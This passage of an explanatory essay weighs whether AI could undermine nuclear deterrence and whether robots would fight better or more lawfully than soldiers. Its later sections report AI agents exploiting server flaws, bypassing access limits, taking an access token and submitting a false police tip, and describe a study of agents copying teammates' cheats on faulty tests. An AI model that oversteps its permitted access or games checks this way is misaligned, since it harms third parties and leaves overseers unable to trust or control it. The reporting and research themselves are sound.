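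Missile defences also would not stop bombs that arrive by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans. A desperate state might smuggle a bomb into the enemy's country, as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia.

### Command systems and faster planning

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the most uncertain. An intruder might blind warning systems or interrupt orders. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over a warning system outright, but thinks AI that finds software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, could help an attacker confuse or delay one.

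The attacker would have to break into some of the best-protected networks in the world and remain there undetected, perhaps for years. If the other side discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that an attack was coming. The attacker could not test its methods on the real network, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Backup systems may also use different software or no software at all.

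Even a successful cyberattack would probably only give the attacker more time. British missile submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government is destroyed, and a cyberattack would not sink them. The attacker would still have to find and destroy the launchers before the effect wore off.

Time matters a great deal when targets move. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is only about 140 square kilometres. Planning software that cut the delay between spotting a truck and attacking it could therefore save many warheads, though it could not shorten the missile's flight. Driving faster is a useful defence because it enlarges the area the attacker must cover.

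A first strike would combine thousands of such steps, and AI could prepare and update the plan much faster than human staff. But the people who ordered it would be risking their own cities on a plan that nobody had tried. Lalwani doubts that a president would unquestioningly accept a claim that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

### How large a lead would be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI would overcome these obstacles quickly. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast that superintelligence, AI much smarter than the best human scientists, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He expected that a lead of a couple of years, or possibly only months, would let one country destroy another's nuclear forces without heavy losses. He imagined sensors that find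 the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

He supports this with the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 or 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The comparison shows what better technology can do to an army, though Stephen Biddle's simulations suggest that Iraqi mistakes also mattered a great deal. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition could win despite missing some targets, and it did miss the mobile missiles.

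*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that Aschenbrenner does not separate. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways while nuclear deterrence still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would let it escape retaliation altogether and decide its rivals' fate. Next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that wrecks infrastructure might bring dominance, but a monopoly would take something like an ocean transparent enough to reveal submarines, or a near-perfect missile shield. The paper presents these as possibilities and does not estimate how likely each one is.

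Much of the disagreement is about time. When Stefanick says 20 years and Sanchez says decades, they are partly predicting how fast research will move. If AI made research ten times faster, 20 years of progress could take two, and forecasts given in calendar years would be wrong. Arguments from physics would hold up better, since seawater blocks radar however well the radar is designed.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion. That depends, in their view, on whether AI improves one side's weapons faster than the other can adapt. A rival could see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and respond to them, but it might not notice if software suddenly became much better at interpreting data its opponent already had. Mobile launchers are therefore the more worrying case, because the images needed to find them may already be in storage.

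A secret advantage would be hard to use as a threat, however. A government that told its rival "we can find all your trucks" would have to prove it, and the proof would help the rival work out what to fix. It could instead keep the secret and attack, but that would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an untested belief. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. Pimpale replies that very accurate weapons with small warheads might keep deaths in a future first strike to tens of thousands, which could weaken the moral restraint against launching one.

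### Would anyone use nuclear weapons against a drone army?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns that millions or billions of armed drones controlled by powerful AI could be an "unbeatable army", able to defeat any military and suppress dissent at home. A nuclear power could threaten to retaliate, but he is not sure this would work, because AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He says the deterrent may hold, but that the stakes are too high to rely on it.

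In a footnote, he raises a more distinctive worry, that an attacker might call the defender's bluff without needing to destroy any submarines. A country facing conquest by drones might not be willing to start a nuclear war to stop them, since a drone attack would be worse than an ordinary attack but not as bad as a nuclear one.

Nuclear threats have long been more believable when a state's survival is at stake than when the dispute is over a small island or a strip of borderland. An automated army could take such places one at a time, without giving the victim enough reason to risk its own cities. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this kind of competition could occur, but they expect the nuclear threat to regain its force once the attacker reaches something vital. An attack on the capital would plausibly have that effect, but it is doubtful that the seizure of a fifth border town would.

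Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many of them also have no ally that has promised to use nuclear weapons to defend them. A superior automated army attacking one of these unprotected countries would face no nuclear deterrent, even if every submarine stayed hidden.

### The danger of fear

Deterrence could become less safe even if no one learned to overcome it, because governments act on what they think a rival may soon be able to do. A government that feared losing its deterrent could build more warheads, scatter its missile trucks or let junior commanders launch without orders from the capital. All of these make a disarming strike harder, but the last also makes an unauthorised launch easier. Relying more on launch on warning would similarly increase the risk of a mistaken launch, because leaders have so little time to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but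 Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for checking a warning and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could reduce it to less than ten.

Fear that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence may do harm even if it is misplaced. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in bombers and then in missiles. AI capabilities will be even harder to judge because, unlike bombers on a runway, they don't show up in satellite photographs.

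A frightened government might also attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A country that expected a rival's AI to make it defenceless within a year might strike the rival's data centres before that happened.

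Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this danger into a form of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each power would know that if it tried to gain a monopoly through AI, others would sabotage the project, first by hacking and, in the extreme case, by bombing. To limit escalation, they propose giving clear warnings about which actions would bring which responses, being more open about data centres, and building them far from cities.

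The scheme requires a rival to notice the dangerous project in time and judge it correctly. It is much easier to see a missile silo under construction than to tell whether a data centre is training a slightly better chatbot or a system that can find submarines. Pimpale adds that sabotage would have to come before the decisive systems had been trained, when the evidence would be weakest. He also considers a treaty to limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for weapons research, but sees little reason for the leading country to sign one that helps only its rival.

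The Modern War Institute essay notes that constant doubt about the nuclear balance may feed an arms race but may also reduce the temptation to strike first. A leader who cannot tell real submarines from decoys has a strong reason not to attack, but one who doesn't know whether a rival has solved that problem also has a reason to keep more missiles ready to launch at short notice.

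## Which failings of soldiers would machines lack?

In 2005 Gordon Johnson, who led robotics work at the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, told the New York Times that robots would do a better job than human soldiers. "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders," he said. They also don't get hungry, and they don't care if the soldier next to them has just been shot. *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to the Battlefield* (Weiner, 2005) reports that Johnson thought robots could take on many infantry missions by 2015. That was much too early, since the ground robots now in Ukraine mostly carry supplies and people steer them. But his mistake about the date doesn't mean he was wrong about how robots compare with soldiers.

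Soldiers sometimes fail to carry out orders because they freeze, collapse from exhaustion, break down or run away. They also sometimes do what they were told not to do, such as taking revenge on villagers, looting, torturing prisoners or committing rape. A general might want robots mainly because they don't tire or run away, while a civilian living near the front would care more about whether they take revenge. A machine's indifference to a comrade's death matters to both, because losing a friend can leave some soldiers unable to fight and drive others to murder.

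### Did most soldiers refuse to shoot?

The most famous claim about soldiers' failings is that most of them don't fire at the enemy. S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that on average no more than 15 per cent of American infantrymen fired in a Second World War engagement, and that only about a quarter did even in the best companies. He believed that ordinary men had learned to fear aggression so deeply that they couldn't pull the trigger.

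If Marshall was right, only 30 men in a company of 200 would be shooting, so 30 robots that always fired could replace all 200. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, brought the claim into the debate about robots. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives the source of the 15 per cent figure as interviews with 400 men, but Marshall had claimed to have interviewed about 400 companies.

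Marshall almost certainly hadn't collected the data he claimed to have on how many soldiers fired their weapons. An article in American Heritage (1989) describes what the historian Roger Spiller found when he looked for it. Marshall said he needed two to four days to interview a company about one day of fighting. At that pace, interviewing 400 companies would have taken him until the autumn of 1946, more than a year after the war ended. In later lectures the number of companies rose to 603, and then it fell to "something over 500". His surviving notebooks contain no tallies. John Westover, the assistant who was usually present at the interviews, did not remember him asking who had failed to fire.

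Marshall did interview troops closely after the fighting on Makin Island in the Pacific, but the official account of that battle describes too much shooting. At one point an engineer ran along the shore shouting that 150 Japanese soldiers were in the trees. Men began firing at trees and bushes, and officers could not make them stop, even after the engineer admitted he had seen nobody.

Westover later defended Marshall, his old chief, in *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*, a reply to the magazine. He conceded that Marshall had invented a precise number for something nobody could measure, but said he had seen many soldiers who moved only under direct orders, and some who preferred the guardhouse to facing fire. He added that asking soldiers whether they had fired would be about as reliable as asking schoolchildren whether they had brushed their teeth. That is a fair reason for not asking, but it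 leaves the 15 per cent figure without a source. For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed an officer who had escorted Marshall in Korea, and concluded that the figure was probably a guess.

The number would not prove much even if it were accurate. Engen (2011) points out in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that Marshall could have seen most companies after only one action, so he could not have known whether the same men held back every time. Soldiers also have good reasons not to shoot. They may see no target, have orders to wait or want to avoid revealing their position. Canadian officers who commented on the volume of rifle fire in wartime questionnaires usually complained that there was too much, and none complained that there was too little.

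A robot that always fired would therefore not be worth six or seven riflemen. It might instead correct the opposite failing, firing too early, because software does not get nervous and can wait until the enemy is close. It would still have to recognise the enemy, since a robot with poor image recognition would also shoot at trees.

### Breakdown and desertion

There is much better evidence that soldiers wear out. Arkin cites a figure of 504,000 American servicemen lost to psychiatric collapse in the Second World War, enough to fill about fifty divisions.

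In a well-known study from the Second World War, two doctors, Swank and Marchand, found that 98 per cent of soldiers who survived 60 days of continuous combat became psychiatric casualties. Duane Schultz, a writer of popular history, connects the finding with the fighting on the beaches and in the hedgerows of Normandy. Swank (1946) stressed that many of the casualties were stable and willing soldiers who broke down under long, unrelieved strain of a kind that earlier soldiers had rarely if ever faced. The National WWII Museum's *WWII Post-Traumatic Stress* adds that army psychologists in Normandy saw soldiers' effectiveness fall sharply after 30 days.

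Most soldiers, however, did not fight for 60 days without a break. Jones, in *Psychiatric Lessons of War*, describes a study by Beebe and Appel that counted only the days on which a soldier's company suffered at least one casualty. In the Mediterranean, the average rifleman reached his breaking point after 88 such days. This took nearly two years, because such days occurred about once every eight calendar days.

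Few men lasted that long. Death, wounds, transfers and other causes removed nine-tenths of a company's original soldiers within 50 of these combat days. Beebe and Appel projected that psychiatric breakdown alone would have taken 210 days to remove as many. If soldiers left at a steady rate, which is a crude assumption, breakdown would account for only about a quarter of the losses. Robots would not suffer psychiatric breakdown, but shellfire could still destroy them, so an army of robots would still need a constant supply of replacements.

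Armies have also found ways to reduce breakdown. In Tunisia in 1943, the army psychiatrist Fred Hanson returned more than 70 per cent of 494 patients to combat after 48 hours, mostly by letting them rest and telling them they would soon rejoin their units. In Vietnam, where soldiers served for a year and often rested in a secure base between short fights, combat fatigue made up less than 5 per cent of American casualties. But soldiers can rest only if others take their places, so the advantage of machines is greatest for a country that is short of people.

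Ukraine is such a country, and its soldiers have been leaving in very large numbers. *Number of AWOL and desertion proceedings surged in 2025* reports that by the end of October 2025 the authorities had registered 311,327 criminal cases since the full-scale invasion, about 255,000 for absence without leave and 56,200 for desertion, which means leaving with no intention of coming back. October's total of 21,602 was a monthly record, according to the Kyiv Independent. Ukraine then classified the figures. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the new defence minister, said that 200,000 soldiers were absent. A deputy corps commander told the Kyiv Independent that if those fit for combat returned, Ukraine could counterattack along the entire front.

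Russia has the same problem, probably on a smaller scale. *Punishments for desertion*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a UN investigator's estimate that over 50,000 Russian soldiers have deserted since 2022, nearly 10 per cent of the Russian force in Ukraine. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Investigation finds 20,000 court cases filed in Russia over refusal to serve* (2025) gives a much lower number, but it counts only cases that reached court. Comparing those 20,000 court cases with Ukraine's 311,000 investigations doesn't show how much more often Ukrainians desert, because many Ukrainian investigations never reach court and a soldier who leaves twice can be counted twice.

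A robot may break or be captured, but it won't desert. On these figures, that alone could help Ukraine more than any improvement in marksmanship. If robots took over the deadliest jobs, the remaining soldiers might also have less reason to leave. Some deserters object to the war itself, though, and whether a government should be able to fight without soldiers who can object is a political question.

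### Why robots might commit fewer crimes

Arkin is more interested in the crimes that soldiers commit. He does not expect robots to behave perfectly, but he thinks they could eventually keep the laws of war better than people do. He gives six reasons:

1. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain.
2. Robots will eventually have better sensors than people, such as radar that can see through walls.
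3. Designers can leave out the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgment, such as fear and anger.
4. Robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit every new fact into what they already believe.
5. Robots can combine information from more sources, and do it faster, before firing.
6. A robot working alongside soldiers can monitor everyone's conduct and report crimes.

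Human soldiers could also benefit from better sensors and faster data processing. Fear, anger, stress and silence are more distinctively human failings.

For anger and silence, Arkin relies heavily on a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office carried out in Iraq in 2006. A mental health team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, mostly in combat units. About 10 per cent reported that they had mistreated noncombatants, meaning that they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or had needlessly hit or kicked someone. Other answers were worse:

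| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as soldiers with low levels. Violations were also more common among those who had lost a member of their team. These findings fit Arkin's argument well, since a robot would not grieve for a fellow soldier or want revenge.

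The survey did not measure how many people had committed murder, torture or rape, and the 10 per cent includes people who had only broken things. Some people conceal what they have done even in an anonymous questionnaire. Heavy combat may also make soldiers angrier and more violent, so removing the anger might not remove all the violence associated with it.

The attitude questions are also easy to misread. In the survey, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade, but some of them may have been unsure. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, cites the survey as evidence that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report one.

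The survey also found a problem that an army could fix with better sergeants, without using robots. More than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the Marines did not agree that their leaders had made clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants.

A military could use cameras to deal with soldiers' silence about crimes. Arkin's proposal that robots should report crimes is sensible, but an unarmed robot could do this too, and the recording is useful only if someone outside the unit sees it.

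Machines would lack some motives for crime, since a robot has no use for a villager's jewellery and no sexual desire. But soldiers mostly loot, torture and rape when they are living among civilians or holding prisoners, and attack drones do neither. If an army captured a town with drones and then policed it with people, its soldiers would still have many of the same opportunities to commit these crimes.

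Remotely operated drones have already provided a partial test of the claim about self-protection, because their pilots are usually far from danger. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry reported that Russian drone operators had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and found that the attacks were crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims through a camera and had no need to shoot first to save themselves. Removing fear can prevent killings that result from fear, but the commission concluded that the purpose of these attacks was to spread terror.

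### The airliner and the warship

Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The Navy's investigators concluded that sailors under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

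This example supports Arkin's argument well because software could have avoided the crew's mistake without better sensors, by reading the altitude directly from the radar. But altitude was only part of the evidence. A sailor believed he had picked up a military identification signal from the aircraft, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings. Software would have had to decide how much weight to give each of these.

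A programmer would have to make those choices in advance. If the programmer assumed that any aircraft approaching during a battle and ignoring warnings was hostile, the software would contain much the same assumption that misled the crew. Stress would not affect the software, but the assumption would apply on every ship that used the same program.

The case also supports Arkin's point about self-protection. The captain had hundreds of sailors aboard and only a few minutes to decide. An uncrewed ship could have waited, since a mistake would have endangered only the ship. But a navy might not want to risk a billion-dollar vessel that way, though it would accept the risk much more easily for a cheap robot. How readily machines hold fire will therefore depend partly on how willing their owners are to lose them.

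### Telling civilians from fighters

A calm robot is no safer for civilians if it cannot recognise them. Johnson told Weiner that people had asked him what would happen if a robot destroyed a school bus instead of the tank parked nearby. He answered that the military would not let robots make such a decision until it was confident that they could.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that the real difficulty is what "civilian" means. The laws of war define civilians roughly as everyone who is not a combatant, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An engineer cannot turn that description into code. A bus and a tank look different, but a man with a rifle may be an insurgent or a farmer guarding his goats, and a soldier tells which by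 working out what the man is doing and why.

Small error rates also matter a lot when fighters are rare. Suppose 100 fighters live among 9,900 civilians, and software classifies people in both groups correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will mark 95 fighters and 495 civilians for attack, so about five in six of the people it marks will be civilians. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it will mark nearly all the fighters and about ten civilians. Soldiers make mistakes in the same conditions, but they can question people, search them or ask a neighbour.

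Arkin accepts much of this. In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* (IEEE Spectrum), he lists among the unsolved problems target discrimination and recognising people who are out of the fight because they are wounded or have surrendered. In response, Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, proposes limiting robots to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. They would work alongside soldiers, who could override them, and fight in intense wars between states rather than against insurgents. He favours a moratorium on deploying such weapons until researchers have shown that the weapons can protect civilians better than soldiers do.

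These limits make his argument more plausible but also much narrower. His main evidence of human misconduct comes from Iraq, where American troops were fighting insurgents, and he would keep robots out of that kind of war. Fewer civilians are likely to be present when two armies fight in open country, so better behaviour there would save fewer of them. And because he wants people to remain on the battlefield, he is not defending a fully automated military.

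He also answers those who think robots will never reach the required standard. If AI researchers believe that machines can't outperform soldiers even on narrow missions where people are at their worst, he says, they are implying that artificial intelligence itself is unattainable. This is a strong argument, and better image recognition has made it stronger. But an army might deploy robots long before they met his standard, because they were cheaper than soldiers or because it had run out of soldiers.

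### Anger and mercy

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, does not think better recognition would be enough. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argued that a decision to kill someone requires a person to consider that particular case, and that following rules correctly is not a substitute for doing so.

George Orwell described a case of this kind from the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he did not fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed too much like himself. Shooting the man would have been lawful, so a robot that met Arkin's standard of obedience to the laws of war would be free to fire. Designers could add more generous rules, but enemy soldiers would soon learn to exploit a rule that spared every man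 holding up his trousers.

Surrender is more pressing, because the law forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines how hard it would be for a machine to recognise surrender. A white cloth may be a sign of surrender, a trick or laundry. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. One robot had already blown up at the entrance to their shelter, and when another approached, the soldiers held up a piece of cardboard saying they wanted to surrender. The human operators read it and stopped the attack. Software can read writing too, but someone would have had to anticipate that soldiers might surrender to a robot this way.

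Arkin answers that the present level of civilian deaths is "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and that, if robots would kill fewer innocent people, there may be a moral duty to use them. This argument is hard to dismiss, because most people in a war zone would presumably rather have a lower chance of being killed than know that a human had thought about whether to kill them.

But whether the chance would be lower depends on how often soldiers are merciful as well as how often they are cruel. The Iraq survey asked whether soldiers had kicked anyone, but the results Arkin quotes don't include how many soldiers could lawfully have fired and didn't. Without an estimate of that number, we can't say how many people would die because an army had removed mercy along with anger.

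### Commanders who want atrocities

Arkin lists many reasons why people kill civilians in war, taken from the writer Hugo Slim. They include revenge, genocidal thinking, the wish to punish a population into compliance and the belief that killing civilians will help them win. Arkin says such thinking is alien to AI and likely to remain so.

Soldiers often take revenge on their own initiative, and machines would prevent such crimes when they are against orders. But when a government punishes a region or exterminates a minority, its leaders have usually made the decision, and machines would make their orders easier to carry out. A machine can kill the people on a list without hating them. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide needed roughly 200,000 people to take part in the violence, while a government with capable machines could commit genocide without needing so many people to share its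 hatred.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) raised a related problem about blame. If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, the programmer can say that its behaviour was unpredictable, the commander can say that nobody ordered it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do. *Warfare* replies that someone must still decide to switch the weapon on, and that this person may be a better candidate for blame than the machine.

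This reply works best when the harm was foreseeable, and less well when the weapon did something its user had no reason to expect. A commander who deliberately sends robots to kill villagers is plainly guilty, but that guilt may be harder to prove than if the commander had sent soldiers. Soldiers who take part in a massacre can testify years later, whereas the robots' records would probably belong to the army that sent them.

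As a safeguard, Arkin's design builds the law into the machine through an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that breaks its rules, whoever ordered it. If it worked, it could stop an honest army's robots from carrying out a rogue officer's unlawful order. It would be much less useful against a criminal government, because that government would control the software. Its army could install different rules after inspectors had approved the original ones.

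## Do machines follow orders more reliably than soldiers?

A leader who replaced soldiers with machines would gain a more reliable force only if the machines did what he wanted. Even a machine with no will of its own can fail to carry out an order as worded, carry it out in a way he did not intend, or obey someone who has no right to command it.

Suppose a commander orders drones to stop all traffic over a bridge. If the enemy jams the drones' radio link and the drones crash into the river, they have not done what he said. If they destroy the commander's own retreating trucks, they have done what he said but not what he meant. If the enemy steals the access codes and sends the drones against the commander's headquarters, they may carry out the attack perfectly, but they are obeying the wrong person.

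Machines already do simple, literal tasks better than people, who may forget or panic. But a soldier ordered to stop all traffic at a bridge would know to let his own side's ambulances through, even if nobody had said so.

### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth.

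Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. Fox News dates the incidents to March and April 2003.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, explains that the Patriot system misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The batteries were there to shoot at such missiles, so in firing on the aircraft they followed their instructions but defeated the purpose of having air defence.

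The Defense Science Board found that the firing procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, which leaves no time for discussion. But the nine missiles were spread over 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The radio system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

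Patriot's error rate depends on whether one counts engagements or flights. American batteries fired in 11 engagements, and two of those, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. That is about one shootdown per 20,000 coalition flights. The rates differ so much because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

The Army had plenty of warning. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's weapons tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that Patriot crews would have shot down friendly planes in tests if they had been using real missiles. Hawley found that information about these mistakes never reached operator training. He describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

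Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the crews, because they did what the Army had trained them to do. A person who can stop a weapon is a weak safeguard if his superiors have taught him not to. In this case the soldiers, like the machines, followed their instructions too closely. Hawley and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

### AI agents that work around restrictions

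Patriot's software followed fixed rules. AI agents are language models that can use tools, such as web browsers, to carry out a task. They choose many of their own steps, so they can go wrong in ways nobody thought to forbid.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour the company found in its Claude models on real websites, some run by American government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got round barriers to restricted data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

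Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, unable to reach a scientific tool on a university's website, found a script there that would return any file. The model used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

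The false tip came from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July 2026, on a police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a message in which it claimed to have information. It arguably followed the wording of its instructions, but anyone who understood their purpose would have known not to send the message. Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September.

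Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Armies value persistence in soldiers, but they also expect soldiers to respect restrictions. A commander who tells a unit to reach a town by nightfall does not want it to cut through a neutral country.

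The October report is a collection of cases, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate for one test, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower, but a military might well want similar safeguards off.

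The models may have attacked because they thought everything was part of the simulation, but that may not be the whole explanation. In an assessment of other hacking incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked despite acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. But the models' behavior looks much more like overzealousness than mutiny, because they never abandoned their assigned exercises, never hid evidence of what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop.

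### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents learn to break rules from one another. He gave them programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore cheated, for example by detecting the test and returning the answer needed to pass.

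The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a separate session with a model. In many experiments, the agents could open a record of their teammates' work, marked "accepted" or "rejected". The results below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
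| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. No work was marked as accepted. Over three further rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent, but it reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. So warnings can work, but much better before the system has approved cheating than afterwards.

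Models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. So an army couldn't safely choose a model by its maker's reputation.

Not all of this carries over to weapons. The software that steers an attack drone through its last kilometre tracks part of an image, and does not read other drones' notes or look for loopholes. Vaid's agents also faced a task they could not complete honestly, and nobody would die if they cheated.

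The findings are more relevant to planning software, since militaries already use language models to suggest targets. Suppose a headquarters requires two independent sources for each target, but its automatic check only counts the sources. If one agent lists the same report twice and the check accepts it, other agents that read the record may do the same. Human staff also copy colleagues who get away with cutting corners, but agents could spread the habit through a whole headquarters in minutes.

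### When every machine has the same fault

When machines share software or data, a common-cause failure can make even a force of individually reliable machines unreliable.

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about ten drones fail on each mission, and the number is nearly always between two and 20, so a commander can send a few extra. If instead all the drones share a flaw that appears on 1 per cent of missions, the average is still ten failures per mission, but usually none of the drones fail and occasionally all of them do.

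The army could reduce this danger by buying four designs with unrelated flaws and using 250 drones of each.

| | Independent faults | One shared flaw | Four designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per mission | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none fail | 0.004% | 99% | 96% |
| Chance that at least 250 fail | Almost zero | 1% | 4% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Almost zero | 1% | 0.000001% |

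An army whose drones all share one design has a 63 per cent chance of losing the whole force at least once in 100 missions. If it divides the drones equally among four designs, it will lose a quarter of them more often but will almost certainly never lose them all on the same mission.

However, it is hard to ensure that different systems have unrelated flaws. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students separately write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Across a million test cases, the programs failed on the same ones much more often than chance would predict. AI models from different companies may also share flaws, since they learn from much of the same data.

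Good test results can hide a flaw that the machines share when 99 missions out of 100 go perfectly. An enemy who discovers the flaw can trigger it on the day he attacks, however rarely it occurs by chance.

A common-cause failure can also come from a decision rather than a bug. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

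Soldiers can also make the same mistake together. On Makin Island, one engineer's shout about Japanese troops in the trees set many men shooting. But people with the same training still differ in temperament and experience, and some of them will usually doubt a rumour. Copies of a program don't differ in these ways unless someone designs them to.

### Jamming, hacking and hidden loyalties

Jamming can cut a machine off from its commander, so designers must decide in advance what it does next. If it returns to base, the enemy can force it to retreat by jamming it. If it carries on, nobody can call off the attack when a ceasefire begins. A soldier who loses radio contact has the same problem, but he can reconsider his orders based on what he sees around him.

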